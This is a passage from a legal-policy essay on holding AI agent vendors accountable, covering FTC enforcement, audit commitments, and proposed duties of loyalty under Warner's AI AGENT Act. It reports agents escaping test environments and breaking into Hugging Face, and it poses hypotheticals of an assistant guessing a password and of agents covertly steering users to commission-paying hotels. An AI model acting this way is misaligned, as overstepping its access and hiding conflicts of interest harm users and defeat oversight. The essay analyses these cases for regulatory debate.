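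*AMG Capital* does not clearly prevent either kind of order, since neither requires a payment. But lawyers often call model deletion "algorithmic disgorgement," and a company could argue that the FTC was in effect taking its profits. The political climate is also unfavorable to such orders. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review existing orders and seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation." An order to delete a large general-purpose model would be an obvious candidate for such a challenge.

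### Responsibility for an agent's acts

An AI company could blame its agent, much as an adware company could blame its distributors. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected that excuse at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. He compared an agent to any other tool and said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" He also thought companies use human-sounding language about agents to avoid responsibility for results they caused, IAPP reported.

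Ferguson's comparison fits best when someone instructed the agent. It is less clear how it applies when an agent does something that neither its vendor nor its user requested. His general position suggests that the company would still be responsible, but he stated it in a speech, not in a ruling. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story." IAPP's commentator took this to mean that businesses will need permanent records of who authorized a task, which permissions the agent had and which limits applied. If these records included the options an assistant rejected, they would also help users who suspect it of steering them.

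The FTC's decision in the Rytr case sets a limit. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews, among other things. In 2024, the agency alleged that Rytr gave people the means to deceive others, and the company accepted an order barring it from offering a review-writing service. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, and in December 2025, under his leadership, the FTC set the order aside.

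Mufarrige (2026), who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau but was giving his own views, explained the reversal in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*. He said the complaint had not alleged that Rytr's product was inherently deceptive, that Rytr supplied deceptive marketing materials, or that it knew or had reason to know that a customer would use the tool to break the law. The complaint had also neither shown that injury was likely nor properly accounted for the tool's benefits.

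This reasoning gives little protection to a vendor that steers its own users, because the vendor itself is deceiving them. It could protect a company that supplies a model to other businesses. If a travel agency secretly instructs the model to favor airlines that pay commission, the supplier could argue that it only provided a general tool. That argument would weaken once the supplier learned of the instruction. Mufarrige cites a 1963 case in which a court upheld an order against the owner of the Waltham watch trademark, who knew from complaints that licensees were using the name to mislead buyers. A supplier that received similar complaints about its model and did nothing might face a similar order.

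In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that the company had not properly confined broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. At the end of September, news reports said the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the testing organization that reviewed Anthropic's risk report. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. The consumer data part is closest to the spyware cases. An investigation is not an accusation, and nothing in the reports suggests that the FTC is looking for commercial bias.

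Criminal law fits AI agents less well. Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires that a person "intentionally access" a computer without authorization. According to IAPP, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that an agent's actions are not independent of its creators, but that hacking laws are poorly suited to holding anyone liable for them.

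Suppose a user asks an assistant to find an old invoice, and the assistant guesses a password to enter a supplier's private system. The user did not ask for this, the vendor did not know about it, and the assistant is not a person who can form criminal intent. A prosecutor would have an easier case if the vendor had designed the assistant to get past logins, or perhaps if the vendor knew this happened regularly and left the feature on. Hidden installation does not raise this problem, because a company that writes an installer usually intends it to install something. The FTC can avoid the problem under Section 5, which does not require intent, but only if the practice is unfair or deceptive to consumers.

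### The White House audit commitments

Outside auditors might find a problem before it reaches a court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported on December 3 in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines follow from voluntary commitments the companies made at the White House in September.

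These terms do not specify whether the auditors will look for hidden objectives or undisclosed data flows. An audit of internal controls usually checks whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them. It could plausibly reveal that a vendor kept users' email longer than its policy allowed. It would be less likely to reveal that a shopping assistant favored paying partners, unless the standards required the company to test for this or gave the auditor access to system prompts, ranking rules and commission agreements.

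The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the companies must choose their auditors before the standards are due. An auditor that depends on the company for its fee and access may be reluctant to press for more than the contract requires.

The commitments are voluntary but could have some legal force. IAPP's commentator expects the FTC could act against a company that failed to keep them, presumably because a broken public promise can be deceptive. But the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and a company that hired an auditor on time but didn't let it examine recommendations might not have broken any promise.

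## Disclosure or a duty of loyalty

Whether a company broke spyware law depended mostly on whether it had told users what its software did. Sony BMG could keep limiting copies if it said so on the package, and Sears could track people who had agreed to it on a separate screen. Several academics and advocates, and at least one senator, want the legal test for an AI assistant to be whether it acted for its user. Under that test, a vendor could break the law even if it had disclosed everything.

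A duty of loyalty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest within a task and not to profit from a conflict of interest hidden from them. A person or company that owes this duty is called a fiduciary.

### The limits of a notice

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only if people have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike the terms. An AI agent's user may also never see which options it rejected or how it chose. Some users let an agent work without stopping for approval, so nobody may be watching when it accepts a website's terms.

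The strongest part of this argument concerns the options users never see. Someone who reads "we earn commission from some hotels" learns that the vendor has a conflict of interest, but not which hotels the assistant left out because of it. In the bookshop experiment, warnings and labels did not significantly reduce sponsored choices. This gives the argument some support, although those shoppers made the final choice themselves.

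The Stanford brief proposes at least four obligations for companies that develop or deploy agents:

1. Disclose any material commercial relationship that could influence the agent, such as referral fees or revenue sharing.
2. Do not let the agent steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
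4. Get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive areas such as financial services.

The ban on harmful steering differs most from spyware law because a company cannot comply by disclosing the steering to the user. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare the ban to the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which bars designated platforms from favoring their own products and services.

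The data rule is also strict. A lawyer who trades stocks using a client's information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. By the same reasoning, the operator of a shopping agent would not be allowed to study users' purchases to learn about competitors. A regulator would not have to prove injury, though users suing in federal court probably would.

### Why agency law is not enough

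Human agents already owe loyalty to the people they represent. In *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, Owens and Law (2026) give the example of a real estate agent, who cannot serve both a seller who wants the highest price and a buyer who wants the lowest. Owens and Law want AI agents to have the same duties.

Genasci Smith and colleagues explain why courts are unlikely to apply the existing duty to AI. The law treats software as an instrument of its user, so the program itself cannot be the agent. The program also has no assets to pay a judgment. The vendor probably does not qualify either, because agency law requires the person represented to directly control the agent's actions, and users do not control vendors that way. Congress or a regulator would therefore have to create the duty, though agency law can serve as a template.

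A vendor could also accept a duty of loyalty voluntarily. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* contrasts a fiduciary with a "technology provider," which supplies a tool and leaves the risk with the user, and with a contractor, whose duties depend on the contract. Some current terms of service follow the technology-provider model. A vendor might attract customers by promising loyalty instead. Breaking that promise could be ordinary deception under Section 5.

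Under the Stanford proposal, a company would owe a user loyalty only when an agent under its control used authority that the user had delegated, and only within the delegated task. The proposal is modeled on the federal law on employee benefit plans, which makes companies fiduciaries only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. Genasci Smith and colleagues would begin with sectors such as healthcare and finance, so the first version of the law might not cover their own example of an AI travel agent that books an overpriced partner hotel.

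### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft of a broader bill on June 29, 2026. He introduced it on July 21 as S. 5051, without cosponsors, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee, according to the official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it as pending there shortly afterward. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

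The June draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), combines duties of loyalty with a right of access to large online platforms. It covers "custodial user agents," meaning software that a user has expressly authorized to deal with such a platform, within set limits and in a way the user can revoke. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The system would work as follows:

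1. The agent's provider registers with the FTC, which may let it attest to its own compliance.
2. The FTC or an approved certifier evaluates the registration within 180 days.
3. A user authorizes the agent to act on a platform.
4. The platform admits the agent through a dedicated interface on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. If the platform has its own agent, competitors must get equivalent access.
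5. The FTC can remove the provider from the registry if it or its agent violates the duties.

Platforms could charge for heavy use and turn away an agent for security reasons, but they would have to report each refusal to the FTC, and the agent's provider could appeal. Amazon, which won an order blocking Perplexity's Comet from parts of its store, would generally have to admit a registered agent that met its security standards.

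In return for access, an agent could not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It also could not use the user's data for advertising, profiling or sale. Users could not waive these duties by "any form of user consent." The spyware orders, by contrast, let companies do most things once users had properly agreed. Even human agents can usually accept a payment from the other side if they disclose everything material, deal fairly and get their client's consent.

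The FTC could treat a violation as a breach of one of its rules, which would allow civil penalties for a first offense. It would count each affected user as a separate violation.

The June draft has gaps that matter for hidden commissions. It prohibits conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent," but a commission goes to the company that provides the agent. A court would probably understand what Congress meant, but adding "or its provider" would remove the doubt. The agent must also keep records of "actions taken" for the user. Those records would show which hotel it booked, but not necessarily the cheaper one it passed over. Disclosure is inadequate because users lack that kind of information, and the records might not provide it.

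The FTC would presume that a certified agent complied with the duties unless someone showed otherwise. A certifier could not get most of its revenue from any single agent provider or platform, but it could get all of it from the industry. For example, a certifier that got a tenth of its revenue from each of ten agent companies would qualify, but it might be reluctant to fail any of them.

### Assistants the bill may leave out

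Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's own browser and appear to the website as the user. The bill assumes that agents will access a platform through a special interface, but many of the desktop assistants released in 2026 work through the user's screen or browser instead. The bill's definition is broad enough that the duties of loyalty might still apply to these assistants. However, registration is a condition of using the special interface, so their vendors could argue that they never have to register.

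Agents that deal only with smaller businesses fall outside the definition. A travel program that books directly on a small hotel chain's website would owe no duty under the bill, while the same program might owe one if it used a booking platform with 50 million US customers. A chatbot that recommends a hotel but has no authority to book it also seems to be excluded, even though its advice could cost the user just as much.

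It is less certain whether the duty would cover a platform's own assistant. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, thinks Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa acted in the shopper's interest, but Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill assumes that people get their agents from third parties. Goodman's reading fits the June draft better, because the draft lets the FTC set special terms for agents that large platforms provide. Congress should settle the question, since platforms have some of the most direct conflicts of interest.

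### A $180 hotel room

Suppose a user asks a travel program to book a comfortable room for one night. The program books a partner hotel for $180, and the hotel pays the vendor an $18 commission. A comparable room nearby costs $150 but would earn the vendor no commission. The user pays $30 more so that the vendor can earn $18.

If the vendor does not disclose the commission, the FTC could allege deception, as it could over hidden airline commissions. If the vendor owed the user a duty of loyalty, it would breach that duty by steering the user as well as by hiding the commission.

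Now suppose the program displays a clear notice beside the booking: "This hotel pays us a commission." The vendor has probably corrected any deception, but the user still pays $180 and does not know about the $150 room.

| Rule | Without the notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| FTC deception law | Probably deceptive | Probably lawful, unless the vendor promised the best price |
| Stanford proposal, if it covered travel | Breaches the duties to disclose and not to steer | Still breaches the duty not to steer, if $30 is material |
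| AI AGENT Act draft, if the platform is large enough | Probably a violation | Probably still a violation |

A better notice would narrow the difference. The agent could display, "This hotel pays us. A comparable room nearby costs $150. Which would you like?" If the user then chose the partner hotel, perhaps for its pool, the vendor would be following an instruction. But the agent would have to stop and ask, and many people use an agent to avoid such questions. A duty of loyalty is therefore most useful when the agent makes the choice alone.

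The duty would allow some commissions. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* suggests that an agent could use affiliate links, which pay for referrals, if it did not put its own interests ahead of the user's. If the $150 hotel also paid a commission, the program could book it and keep the money.

The program might also choose the $180 room by mistake. That would not be disloyal, though it might breach the draft's separate duty of care. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not specify who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake, so the user might not recover the $30.

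### Specifying and checking loyalty

The example depends on the two rooms being comparable. The expensive one might be quieter or allow free cancellation. Goodman notes that shoppers weigh price and quality against status, ethics and taste, and that an agent may have to guess how much each matters. A plausible but mistaken guess could be hard to tell from favoritism. She also doubts that current systems can produce reliable records of why an agent did something, but thinks government could push companies and researchers to develop better audits.

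Owens and Law argue that if companies understand their agents too poorly to make them loyal, that is a reason not to deploy the agents rather than a reason to leave them unregulated. This would be too demanding if companies had to guarantee loyalty in every case, which nobody can do for human agents either. The June draft instead calls for "reasonable measures" from providers and holds them responsible for a pattern of violations.

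A narrower duty would be easier to check, because a regulator would only have to prove that the commission changed the choice, not that the $150 room was the best in the city. The regulator could show this by running the same requests with and without the commission data, unless the model had learned the preference in training. Such a duty would still cover the most obvious conflict of interest.

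The choice of enforcer also matters. Goodman worries that the bill, particularly its registration requirement, assumes a more independent FTC than exists after *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire members of independent agencies. An agency that can exclude a company's agent from every large platform could misuse a vague standard of loyalty.

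### Users' wishes and other people's interests

Suppose a user who is behind on rent tells an agent to book a $900 suite. Under the June draft, the agent may not cause "any reasonably foreseeable harm" to the user, and the user cannot waive this protection. The vendor's safest course would be to refuse, even though the purchase is legal and the user clearly wants it.

This flaw is serious, but Congress could fix it. The Stanford brief's rule on high-stakes actions suggests one fix, in which the agent explains the problem, asks for confirmation and then does as the user says. Stricter rules might still make sense for a few products, such as payday loans. It is harder to say what loyalty requires when the user has given no clear instruction. Goodman cites the scholars Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, who worry that an agent trained on someone's past purchases could hold that person to old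 tastes.

A perfectly loyal agent can also harm other people. It might reserve refundable rooms at five hotels and cancel four at the last minute, which would suit its user but leave those hotels with empty rooms. Warner's office anticipates a milder problem, agents checking a price thousands of times an hour, and the draft lets platforms limit such traffic or charge for it. The draft would also create a group of federal agencies to propose ways to keep fraud, misuse or genuine mistakes by agents from harming businesses and the government, but the hotel reservations might not fit any of those categories.

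Loyalty has never excused a human agent for defrauding someone else on a client's behalf, and it would not excuse an AI vendor either. The harder cases involve legal conduct that becomes damaging when millions of agents do it. These cases probably need their own rules, such as deposits or limits on simultaneous bookings.

### Shareholders and business models

Scholars have already had much of this argument about social media. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries." He defines an information fiduciary as a person or business that takes on special duties about information because of its relationship with someone (quoted in Haupt 2020, *Platforms as Trustees*). Bills such as the Data Care Act of 2025 (described on Congress.wiki) would impose duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services, but Congress has not passed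 one.

The best-known criticism came from Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. Lina Khan later chaired the FTC. In *Symposium*, their own summary of the essay, Khan and Pozen made several objections, using Facebook as their main example:

- Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users.
- Advertisers pay the company, so it has little economic reason to put users first.
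- Doctors and lawyers use expert judgment on behalf of each client and need sensitive information to do so. Facebook provides access to a network and collects far more data than that requires.
- A weak fiduciary law could take the place of stronger reforms aimed at the company's business model and market power.

Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* answers the objection that a duty of loyalty to users would conflict with directors' duties to shareholders. Corporate law places those duties on directors, while Balkin's proposed duty to users would fall on the company. Directors must have the company obey the law, so if the law required loyalty to users, they would have to comply even at some cost to shareholders. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock already act as fiduciaries for customers while their directors owe duties to shareholders.

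Tuch's answer is convincing on the law, but it does not remove the economic incentive. He accepts that strict duties might force companies to change how they do business and give up some income, and says such changes may be desirable. The incentive also exists outside social media. According to Owens and Law, Walmart's chief executive told investors in April 2026 that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35% more than those who did not. This shows how a company can profit from an assistant that encourages spending, although it does not show that Sparky steers anyone, because people planning a large purchase may be more likely to use it.

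The comparison with doctors and lawyers fits an AI agent better than it fit Facebook. An agent that books travel or manages money makes choices for a particular person and needs some private information to do the job. But Khan and Pozen's warning about weak reforms still applies. If only one company's agent worked well with a dominant store, users would have little choice about whom to trust, even with a duty of loyalty. Warner's bill partly addresses this by requiring platforms to admit competing agents.

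### Costs for small developers

The duties in the June draft apply to agent providers of any size. Even someone who runs an agent only for personal use counts as a provider and would have to register before the agent used a platform's interface. A hobbyist with an open-source shopping agent would owe much the same duties as Google, including record-keeping. The restrictions on data could also make free products harder to finance. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the restrictions to push providers toward subscriptions and flat fees. A large company can more easily support a free agent with income from its other businesses.

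The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) argues that the bill would help small companies by letting start-ups compete on equal terms with the largest ones. This is plausible, since being blocked from Amazon's store would hurt a start-up more than having to register. Self-attestation could also keep the cost of registering low.

Congress could exempt people who run agents only for themselves from the duties of loyalty, because they have no customers to betray. Platforms would still need a way to identify those agents and stop them from causing damage.
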